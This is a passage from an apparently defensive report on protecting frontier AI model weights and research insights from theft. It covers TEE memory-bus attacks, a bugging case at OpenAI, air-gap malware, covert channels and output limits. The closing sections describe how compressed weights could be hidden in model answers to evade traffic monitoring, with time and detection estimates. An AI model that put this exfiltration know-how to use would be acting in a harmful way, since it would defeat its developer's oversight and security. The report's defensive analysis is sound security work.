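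In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this method to current server memory. They built the interposer with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, and used it on machines that included fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. They took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. On the AMD machine, they extracted signing keys from encryption software inside a protected virtual machine. A newer AMD feature didn't prevent this because it hides encrypted data only from the host's software, not from someone reading the wires.

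None of the three boards read an accelerator's own memory. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, that memory is unencrypted, but it is sealed in the same package as the processor, where a board in a memory slot can't reach it. Chuang and colleagues instead used a stolen Intel key, which let them present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. They did not steal any weights, but a key server that relied on such attestations would have sent the key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

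An attacker may not have to enter the developer's data centre. If the key server accepts a report from any genuine chip, the attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at leisure and use it to forge reports. A developer can prevent this by accepting only machines it knows. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects, which had let anyone join with a valid attestation, have begun to check where a machine is or to approve individual processors. Those checks do not stop an attacker who puts an interposer in an approved machine.

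The TEE.fail attack required changes to the server's operating system as well as its hardware to capture the right data, so someone with only physical access, such as a cleaner, could not have done it alone. A dishonest operator could, and so could hackers who already controlled the host and had a technician's help. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

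RAND thought that probably only large organisations with a history of physical attacks would develop the skill to break hardware security. That now looks too optimistic for encrypted server memory. Battering RAM includes everything needed to build its board, so others can copy the attack without the expertise to develop it, as burglars did with the attack on Onity locks.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand these attacks. Intel (2025) cited a 2021 paper in which it had said that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering, when an attacker has physical access. It declined to list the first two attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, and TEE.fail did not change its position (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD said it had no plans for a fix (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution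 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel did mention an integrity feature in some newer processors that gives extra protection against redirected addresses. This helps against Battering RAM, but TEE.fail still affects those processor generations because it only has to read data.

The reply is accurate, and a customer who had read the technical papers would have known about the limit. Memory encryption also still does much of what it was built to do, because it hinders hackers who have taken over the host's software. Such hackers are far more common than people who physically tamper with servers.

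But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the building. KU Leuven says it is meant to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself", and a talk announcement from TU Graz lists listening on memory wires among the threats it is supposed to resist. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it could let developers run closed models on customers' own servers, or on internet providers' equipment, and keep control of the weights. In both places, the people with physical access are the ones the developer wants to keep out. Excluding physical attacks therefore removes most of the protection the developer was counting on for those uses, though the exclusion is much easier to accept when the model runs in the developer's own guarded building.

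Physical security can cover part of what the chipmakers exclude. RAND's SL2 calls for guarded data centres and a log of visitors, and SL4 calls for a log of all access and a ban on personal devices near the machines. At SL5 nobody enters unsupervised, and staff rigorously inspect the equipment. Seals or sensors that record every rack opening help because fitting an interposer means opening a server and removing a memory module. The company can check each opening against its repair records and look inside any server opened without a reason. Searching the room for stray devices will not find a board inside a closed case, and the operating system cannot detect Battering RAM's interposer. Guards at the data centre cannot prevent someone from altering a memory module in the factory or in transit, a route the Battering RAM paper describes as realistic.

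In a rented building, the AI company has to trust the provider's vetting and logs, and may never learn who opened its racks. If the site is overseas, the local government could also order staff to cooperate. An intruder in a guarded building might have only minutes with a machine, whereas an operator working with the attacker can take it out of service for a week by claiming it needs maintenance.

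Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access, so this argument does not cover them. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious cloud host infers secrets from a protected virtual machine by watching how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel says that careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, cites a paper on using software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys.

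### Stronger hardware

The dictionary method would fail if the scrambled form of a value changed every time the processor wrote it, because an eavesdropper could no longer look the value up. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers worked that way, but it could protect only about 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to reach a terabyte, which is closer to what a large model needs. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so this fix would require new chips.

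Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical change, the secure weight module. This sealed, tamper-resistant device would store a model's weights and do all the calculations with them inside. It would take in text and return answers, and its hardware would have no instruction for reading out the weights. Banks already keep encryption keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules. Those contain fairly simple chips, however, while a weight module would need the power of a full AI accelerator.

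The proposed module's main advantage is that it would give attackers much less to attack. Even the best TEE system depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would keep weights in write-once storage, separate from the memory for inputs and outputs, and an independent monitor would raise an alarm at any invalid operation. The design might also be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that certain leaks cannot happen, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets.

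Nobody has built such a module, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete version to be several years from production. They want it to run large models with a slowdown of less than about 10 percent, and they leave open who should hold its keys. Existing standards for tamper resistance were not written with the most capable states in mind, and leading firms estimate that protection against those states would take 18 months to four years to develop. The module would not prevent distillation. Because training changes the weights constantly, a module with a write-once store would protect only finished models, so the training cluster and its technicians would need other safeguards.

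## Hidden microphones and cameras

A hidden microphone or camera can record an AI developer's methods without anyone touching a server, because engineers explain them in meetings, draw them on whiteboards and read about them on screens. A sealed weight module would protect a finished model from the technicians who handle it, but it would not prevent this kind of recording.

### What a recording can reveal

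A camera facing a desk can film passwords as people type them, as in the hotel-room example. It can also film anything on the screen, such as source code or experimental results. A microphone in a meeting room picks up plans, such as when a company will release a model or what it intends to offer a partner. It also picks up details that help with other attacks, such as who is unhappy at work or when a team will be travelling.

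Algorithmic insights are usually the most valuable thing a hidden microphone or camera can capture, because model weights are too large to record this way. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an hour's meeting produces roughly 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text. One terabyte of weights is about 20 million times as much. A camera could capture a page of code for a new training method in a single frame, but filming one terabyte of weights would take more than six years if a screen showed 10,000 new characters every second, each representing half a byte.

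Compressed speech needs only about 7 megabytes an hour, so a 32-gigabyte memory card could hold more than 4,000 hours. Software can transcribe the recordings and search them for technical terms, so nobody has to listen to all of them.

### Why know-how is hard to contain

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight usually exists in several forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' heads. A thief could copy the code, steal a document or get a developer to talk, and protecting the code and documents would not stop the developer from revealing the recipe in conversation.

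How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. The most valuable insights aren't always the hardest to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most language models, which is compact enough to pass on in conversation. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because competitors discover them too, so a company may reasonably decide to guard only a few closely.

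The study lists 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 in RAND's study of weights. They include surveillance from inside and outside a building, capturing reflections, such as a screen's image in a window, and spying through other devices, such as a hacked phone on the meeting table. A recording may be all an attacker needs to steal an insight, whereas it is only one step towards stealing weights. In 2024, RAND scored eavesdropping at 2 out of 5 for crime syndicates and insiders. That score probably understates the danger to insights, because it measured progress towards obtaining the weights.

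The 2026 study drew on 20 experts, mostly through a workshop in May 2025. They rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers of every grade, OC1 to OC5. This seems to conflict with the 2024 scores, which gave amateurs the lowest mark for bribery and extortion. But the newer category also includes former employees and elicitation, and the experts were especially worried about staff who talk too freely at conferences and social events, where an amateur can listen without a budget. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, because the researchers converted the experts' yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore reflect wide agreement that an attack is possible rather than a high chance of success.

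Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add measures to the corresponding levels for weights. A company can choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. ISL1 and ISL2 are largely ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 involve isolated facilities shielded against stray signals, and staff vetting to government standards.

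The main principle at every level from ISL2 up is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people and systems hold all of it. A recorder in one team's meeting room then captures only that team's part. Compartmentalisation works less well for executive meetings, because leaders have to put the parts together to make decisions.

### The OpenAI recording case

In autumn 2026, US prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of bugging such a room. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

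According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September in a San Francisco meeting room that executives used. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Discussions in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

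*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the device as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. OpenAI copied the card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files. The company and the Justice Department have called the contents encrypted, while the FBI agent wrote in the affidavit only that they "may have been".

Investigators used cameras and computer records to trace the device. OpenAI had no camera in the room when someone installed the recorder, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. On 28 September, the day someone compiled the recorder's firmware, they showed him there between 2:18 and 6:30 p.m. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and Alfozan, who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, had no authority to enter it.

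Prosecutors also say that between 24 and 30 September, Alfozan used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building an audio recorder and encrypting its recordings. The complaint does not charge her. About six weeks earlier, he had allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where staff usually met external partners. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools may reveal information to staff who have no right to see it. An agent that can read calendars and floor plans could make it much easier to choose a room to bug, even though room sizes are hardly secret.

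After finding the recorder, OpenAI worked with the FBI, and by 5 October there was a camera in the room. That afternoon, according to the complaint, it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Alfozan also left a bag in a printer room that day. Security staff opened it, found a second, similar circuit board with Alfozan's wallet and identity card, and removed the board. Alfozan collected the bag from lost property the next day and reported several things stolen, including cash and headphones, but the list that Gioino quotes doesn't mention a circuit board.

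The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He faces a single charge under the federal Wiretap Act of using or "endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. Because the charge covers an attempt, prosecutors don't have to show that the recorder captured a usable conversation. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

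Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, but senior officials described the arrest in those terms from the start. Kash Patel, the FBI director, called protecting American work on superintelligence one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had taken model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone would not normally capture any of those things, so even if the statement is accurate, an outsider could have learned about unpublished research from conversations in the room.

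In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which summarises reporting by CNBC. Dozens were allegedly recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about what "may be trade secrets". If that is right, either the recorder found behind the television was in use before 28 September or someone made some of the recordings with another device, such as a phone. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

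The defence replied that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Both sides' statements could be true, because a recording of a confidential meeting could contain a trade secret without proving that the person who made it meant to steal one or gave it to anybody else.

Alfozan's links to Saudi Arabia have come up mainly in arguments over bail. On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said that Alfozan had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and that a member of the Saudi military had booked a later flight that Alfozan's wife and son took out of the country.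 The defence said that the man was the wife's brother-in-law, that the booking was a family matter, and that she had left because of a visa problem.

Tse changed course on 24 November and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), an AFP report, says that Alfozan was to pay half and three long-standing friends would guarantee the rest. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The conditions included an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since asked a judge to return Alfozan to custody, citing extensive ties to Saudi Arabia. Jury selection is due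 to begin on 20 January 2027.

The best-established fact so far is that OpenAI found a recorder in a room its executives used. The trial still has to establish who put it there, what it captured and whether anyone outside the company was involved.

### Recovering typed text from sound

A microphone can also pick up typing. Each key makes a slightly different sound, partly because of its position on the keyboard. In *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (2023), Joshua Harrison, Ehsan Toreini and Maryam Mehrnezhad tested how well software could tell the keys apart. They pressed each of 36 letter and number keys on a MacBook Pro 25 times and turned the sound of each press into an image of its frequencies over time. They trained an image-recognition model to match the images to the keys. The model correctly identified 95 percent of key presses recorded by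 a phone 17 centimetres from the laptop, and 93 percent of those recorded through the video-call service Zoom.

The conditions were favourable because the model was trained on labelled key presses from the same laptop. An attacker would first need a recording of the target typing something the attacker could read. A video call might provide one if the target typed chat messages with the microphone on. At 95 percent accuracy per key, the chance of getting every character of a 12-character password right is about 54 percent, but an attacker who gets 11 right has few alternatives left to try.

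Attackers can recover typed text from sound without labelled examples. In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited* (2005), Li Zhuang, Feng Zhou and Doug Tygar used only a ten-minute recording of someone typing English. Their software used the statistical patterns of the language to match sounds to letters, and recovered up to 96 percent of the characters. It could then be used on random passwords, which have no such patterns. For 90 percent of five-letter passwords, an attacker would have needed fewer than 20 guesses.

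Later work suggests that such attacks are less accurate in everyday conditions. In *Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards Based on Typing Patterns* (2024), Alireza Taheritajar and Reza Rahaeimehr allowed for background noise and individual typing habits, and reported an average success rate of 43 percent. The studies used different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, 95 percent is better read as what is possible with a well-placed microphone and good training data than as a typical result.

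A recorder behind a meeting-room television would be poorly placed for this attack because the keyboards are several metres away and people are talking over them. Typing is more exposed at a desk or on a video call. Muting the microphone helps on calls, and a password manager leaves less to hear because it fills in passwords automatically.

### Which defences would have mattered

The table compares common defences. Its last column assumes that the prosecutors' account is true, which a court has yet to decide.

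| Defence | Effect on covert recording | Effect in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| Room searches | Find devices, often after they have begun recording | Could limit the recording, as the discovery after about two days did |
| Cameras outside the room | Deter some people and help to identify others | Helped investigators but did not prevent the installation |
| Locks that enforce an access list | Keep out people without permission | Might have prevented the installation |
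| Phone ban | Stops recording and photography by phone if staff obey it | No effect on the planted recorder, but might have prevented photographs |
| Careful screen placement | Blocks views from windows, doors and some hidden cameras | No effect on sound |
| Hardware login keys | Make a recorded password useless on its own | No effect on recorded speech |

A lock would probably have been the most useful of these. According to prosecutors, the rule that only executives and their assistants could book the room didn't keep Alfozan out. A lock that opens only for approved badges enforces such a rule and records who goes in. An insider could still follow a colleague through the door or borrow a badge, and someone with approved access could plant a recorder too. The company therefore has to compare the door's records with the room's bookings and ask why anyone was there when no meeting was scheduled.

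OpenAI's staff found the recorder quickly, whether by a search or by luck. A monthly search of the kind RAND suggests at SL3 would have only about a one-in-fifteen chance of falling within any given two-day period. If it relied on radio detectors, it would also miss recorders that save sound to a memory card without transmitting, so someone has to look behind the furniture and screens. A photograph of the back of the television, taken when the room is known to be clean, would let an assistant check for additions in a few seconds before an important meeting.

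The USB defences described earlier would have done little here, because a recorder can use a television's USB port only for power, and blocking data or approving only certain devices doesn't prevent that. Physically covering unused ports would help more, since a recorder without outside power needs a battery, which someone has to come back to replace or recharge.

Cameras in the corridor gave investigators evidence, but footage of an engineer near a meeting room on ten days looks suspicious only in hindsight. A camera inside the room would show more, but it would also film screens and whiteboards, and a hacker who took it over would get the kind of recording the company wants to prevent. A camera outside, aimed at the door, avoids most of this risk. OpenAI's temporary camera was meant only to show who came back to a device the company had already found.

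Phones need a separate rule because they contain a microphone and a camera, and a hacked phone can record meetings without its owner knowing. Storing phones in lockers outside the most sensitive rooms is a cheap way to deal with this. Lockers do much less to stop an insider who means to break the rules, since a thumb-sized recorder fits in a pocket and few companies would want to search their staff. Banning phones only in meeting rooms also wouldn't stop someone from photographing documents at a desk.

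Screens should face away from windows and glass doors, and staff should wipe whiteboards after meetings. This protects against unauthorized people and cameras, but not against an employee who is allowed to open a document and photographs it. Putting the reader's name across the page may discourage that and could help trace a leaked photograph.

Hardware login keys protect accounts even if a password is recorded, and a company can change a password as soon as it suspects a recording. But it can't make a research method secret again once someone has overheard it, so it has to limit what people say and where. Moving sensitive meetings between rooms at short notice, and hiding executives' calendars from staff and AI agents that don't need them, would make it harder for an attacker to know where to plant a recorder.

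## Air gaps, and the problem of carrying the weights out

A hidden microphone can capture a training method, but a thief who wants the model itself has to get terabytes of weights out of the company. A company can make this harder with an air gap, which means keeping a computer or network disconnected from outside networks. Power companies and armed forces isolate their most sensitive systems this way. At SL5, RAND calls for air-gapping all weights except those of models that customers are using.

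### What an air gap leaves in place

An air gap removes the routes that attackers use most. Nobody can email malware to an isolated machine or log in to it from abroad with a stolen password. If malware reaches the machine, the attacker can't send it orders or receive files from it over the internet.

An isolated training cluster still needs code, data and software updates, and researchers need to take their results away. Technicians bring in spare parts and sometimes a laptop for diagnosing faults. Updates are especially awkward because the cluster can't download them. Someone has to carry them in, and until then the cluster runs software with flaws that attackers can read about. At SL3, RAND allows seven days to install critical security fixes on production systems.

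Isolated networks also connect to the outside by accident. Many networks that hold American secret and top-secret material run software that constantly tries to reach the internet, to alert staff to any gap in the isolation. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year, a figure that could refer to each network or to all of them together. Either way, accidental connections happen often enough for a patient attacker to wait for one.

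RAND also describes an attacker who disrupts an important service, hoping that staff hurrying to repair it will plug a debugging device into the isolated network. SL5 therefore forbids breaking the isolation even while a critical system is down. This rule will be hard to keep when the system earns the company's revenue.

### Malware that crosses on USB drives

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known malware toolkits built to cross air gaps. It counted 17, including three known only from leaked documents. All 17 used USB drives to carry data in or out, attacked Windows computers and spied on their targets. ESET attributed them all to the kind of group that states typically sponsor or run.

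Most of the frameworks began with an internet-connected computer in the same organisation. When someone inserted a USB drive, malware on that computer copied itself onto the drive, then crossed the gap when the person plugged the drive into an isolated machine. In rarer cases the attackers used no connected computer, and ESET concluded that an operator or collaborator on site prepared the drive, ran the malware and brought the stolen files out.

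The malware started running on the isolated machine by the same methods as any infected memory stick, either a flaw in Windows or a disguised file the user would want to open. About half the frameworks could only send information out, so their operators couldn't issue new instructions and the malware had to carry a fixed list of what to look for.

ESET found no case, confirmed or suspected, of malware crossing an air gap by sound, light or radio. RAND's examples of claimed cases include badBIOS, which a security researcher reported in 2013 and believed could communicate by ultrasound, but no one else has confirmed it. ESET argues that companies should first block the methods attackers have already used, and worry about theoretical ones later. This is sensible advice, but such attacks could have gone unnoticed. Security companies find much of their malware through reports from customers' computers,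 and isolated computers don't send any. Several of the frameworks operated for years before anyone exposed them. A radio signal may also leave nothing for an investigator to find once it has stopped, unlike an infected drive, which leaves files.

Disabling USB ports is the best defence here too, according to ESET (2021). If staff need some ports for their work, a company can clean every drive before it crosses the air gap and stop programs from running directly from it.

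### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the most famous malware to cross an air gap, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* describes how operatives got a USB device carrying the worm into a Windows computer. The worm exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files to run without a click. It then looked for the Siemens software that controlled the centrifuges, changed their speed and showed the operators normal readings. Many people believe the United States and Israel were behind it, although neither government has acknowledged this.

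In the Yahoo News account that RAND cites, the mechanic whom the front companies got into the plant plugged the USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's device. Before that, the operation had also attacked five of the plant's suppliers. If this account is right, even an operation with the resources of two leading cyber powers relied on a person to cross the air gap.

Stuxnet could sabotage its target without sending anything back, although it did gather information about Siemens engineering projects on the machines it infected, as SecurityWeek notes. A thief has to get into the system and also get the data out.

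### GoldenJackal and later cases

The spying group GoldenJackal built tools to cross an air gap in both directions. ESET found them at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group used a second, more flexible set against a government organisation in an EU country. ESET couldn't establish how the group first got in. The embassy attack worked roughly as follows, with some steps inferred from the group's other tools.

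1. Malware on an internet-connected computer copies itself to any USB drive that someone inserts, probably disguised as a folder.
2. An employee carries the drive to an isolated computer and opens the folder, which starts the malware there.
3. The malware writes a description of the isolated computer to the drive.
4. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware sends the description to the attackers, whose server replies with more programs.
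5. On the drive's next trip, those programs run on the isolated computer without any action by the employee.
6. The isolated computer puts stolen files on the drive, and the connected computer sends them out.

The attackers relied on an embassy employee who regularly moved files between the two computers, and they did not need anyone there to be disloyal. Any isolated network that people use for work has someone who moves files on and off it.

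Attackers are still developing such tools. SecurityWeek's *North Korean APT Targets Air-Gapped Systems in Recent Campaign* reports on five new ones that a group linked to North Korea used in a campaign discovered in December 2025. Other networks are less isolated than their owners may think. A network that shares even one machine with a connected network has no air gap in the strict sense. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes how a group called Velvet Ant used internet-facing systems to reach networks with no direct internet connection, and kept access to them for up to ten years.

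### How long a model takes to copy

A spy can fit thousands of diplomatic reports on a small memory stick, but a frontier model is far larger. A model with a trillion parameters (weights) at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table compares the time needed to send the model with the time needed to send a 256-bit encryption key.

| Speed | Comparable to | 2-terabyte model | 256-bit key |
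|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | A fast data-centre link | 27 minutes | Instant |
| 100 megabits a second | An ordinary office or home connection | 44 hours | Instant |
| 1,000 bits a second | A fast covert channel | About 500 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 bit a second | A slow covert channel | About 500,000 years | About four minutes |

A covert channel carries data through something not meant for that purpose, such as the noise of a fan. Even the fast ones are too slow for stealing a whole model, though slow ones can leak a key or a password. A thief therefore has to send the weights over a network or carry them out on a drive. A thief who steals a key would still need an encrypted copy of the weights to decrypt, perhaps from a backup or a carelessly discarded drive.

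Algorithmic insights are also small enough to leak this way. The text of an hour-long meeting is about 50 kilobytes, which would take less than seven minutes to send at 1,000 bits a second, and between four and five days at one bit a second.

### Sound, light, heat and radio

Mordechai Guri, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, has led much of the work on covert channels. In slides for his 2018 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Guri lists acoustic, electromagnetic, magnetic, electric, optical and thermal channels, and says the research assumes that the attacker already has a foothold inside the isolated network. Malware has to be running there to turn data into a signal, and a receiver has to be close enough to pick it up.

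Five of the group's demonstrations show the range of methods. In *AirHopper* (2014), malware made a screen's cable emit radio signals that a nearby phone could receive. *BitWhisper* (2015) sent data by heating one computer enough for temperature sensors in a neighbouring computer to detect. *Fansmitter* (2016) varied the speed of a computer's fan, and *LED-it-GO* (2017) flashed a hard drive's activity light. *RAMBO* (2024) produced radio signals by controlling when the computer used its memory. The last two columns are calculated from each channel's highest reported rate and the sizes above.

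| Demonstration | Highest rate | Distance | 256-bit key | 2-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | 480 bits a second | 1 to 7 metres | Half a second | About 1,000 years |
| BitWhisper | 8 bits an hour | Up to 40 centimetres | 32 hours | About 230 million years |
| Fansmitter | 900 bits an hour | Up to 8 metres | 17 minutes | About 2 million years |
| LED-it-GO | 4,000 bits a second | Depends on the light sensor, which must see the light | Under a tenth of a second | About 130 years |
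| RAMBO | 1,000 bits a second | About 3 metres, or 7 at lower rates | A quarter of a second | About 500 years |

The demonstrations don't usually reach their highest data rate at their longest distance, and they would be harder to carry out in a noisy data centre than in a laboratory. But they show that a computer can still communicate after its network card is removed.

Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, sent whole models over a hidden channel by hiding one byte of the weights in the opening signal of each Wi-Fi transmission. Over a stable, fast connection, they could leak the largest of their four models within two hours. These were small models of the kind that recognise images or gestures on a small device. The attack requires a device with Wi-Fi whose chip someone has altered during design or manufacture. At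 one byte per transmission, a 2-terabyte model would need 2 trillion transmissions, or almost 13 years at 5,000 a second.

Barbaza and colleagues also point out that a model often works just as well with a few wrong bits. A thief therefore doesn't need a perfect copy, which matters for the compression methods described below.

Attackers can sometimes steal a key without malware by measuring signals a computer gives off during normal work. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. At SL4, it recommends keeping machines that hold weights away from windows, thin walls shared with outsiders and untrusted devices. It also recommends removing speakers, cameras and Wi-Fi parts the machines don't need. SL5 adds random noise and delays to outgoing connections, which make a faint pattern harder to read.

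### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, which gives their defender an advantage that a bank or a hospital lacks. A customer database may be small enough to leave unnoticed among ordinary traffic. If a company limits how much data can leave the servers that hold its weights, a thief who has beaten every other defence still has to wait for the weights to transfer.

RAND suggests different limits on outgoing data for different security levels. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights if the total output stays below about 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which is 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. At SL4, hardware such as a deliberately slow cable enforces a limit of perhaps 5 percent a year on all connections, so that hackers who take over the software can't raise it. SL5 allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, but several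 people must review each transfer.

RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher using the whole quota for theft would need 167 years to take a 2-terabyte model. But a thief can shrink the model to 500 gigabytes, with decent performance, by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take that much in ten months. The quotas therefore work only alongside the overall limit of 1 percent, which those accounts would reach within two weeks.

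For this reason, RAND recommends a wide safety margin, advising companies to assume that a model's useful size is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory. But the experts it interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

Anthropic adopted a version of this defence in May 2025, when it tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4. It said it had introduced "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth and would block suspicious traffic when it noticed unusual use. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's other systems. Anthropic didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would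 take.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a "deny-by-default" policy, under which its systems can't connect to the internet without explicit approval. This stops malware from sending weights to an unknown server, but a thief could still hide them in traffic the company allows, such as the answers to users' questions.

### Compressing the weights before stealing them

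In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) set out to measure an attack that hides a model's weights in its answers. In their scenario, the attacker has already broken into a server that answers users and can read the unencrypted weights. The company inspects outgoing traffic and allows only as much as its users need. The attacker therefore opens fake accounts, asks questions and hides pieces of the weights in the answers, a technique called steganography.

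Compressing the weights would let a thief get them out sooner. Companies already compress models, typically by a factor of two to four, to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately. A thief can compress further because he can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a shared list of patterns, so they had to store only the entry's number. They repeated this on the remaining errors. They then expanded the model and trained it briefly to recover its abilities.

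The method worked well on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The original scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns about 25 percent. After compression to 1.15 bits per weight, which the paper rounds to a factor of 16, and repair, it scored 54.9 percent. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01 percent as much as the original training used. A model with random weights that received the same training scored no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

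The evidence is weaker for larger models and stronger compression. Qwen2-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at 1.52 bits per weight, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B might shrink by a factor of 160, based on how closely the compressed weights resembled the originals. The researchers didn't test whether the resulting model could answer questions, and they didn't compress a frontier model.

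Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft would take:

time in days = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper assumes a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, compression by a factor of 32, N of up to 200,000, s of up to one-tenth, and a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. With the maximum values of N and s, the formula gives these results.

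| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Time with compression | Chance of escaping detection, without and with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months | 0.2% and 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | Under 4 days | 89% and over 99% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours | Over 99% for both |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | 7 minutes | Over 99% for both |

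The type of output can matter more than compression. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft by a factor of 51, compared with 32 for compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech, so that the servers with the language model's weights would have to send out little more than text.

Several of the assumptions favour the attacker. The compression factor of 32 is twice what worked well on the small model. The paper also assumes the same daily chance of detection whether the attacker uses ten accounts or 200,000, which it acknowledges as a limitation. If that chance were 1 percent, the six-month theft through text would succeed only about 15 percent of the time. The figure of 200,000 fake accounts is also high, since the large-scale distillation that Anthropic alleged involved about 24,000. With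 that many, theft through text would take more than four years even with compression, and theft through text and images about a month.

Compression doesn't make the slow covert channels practical either. Even if a thief could shrink a 2-terabyte model by a factor of 160, sending it at 1,000 bits a second would take more than three years.

Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the weights as defences. One was extra training to make the weights harder to compress, which raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent. Another altered the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this with standard mathematics, although recovering a full model proved much harder than recovering a single layer.

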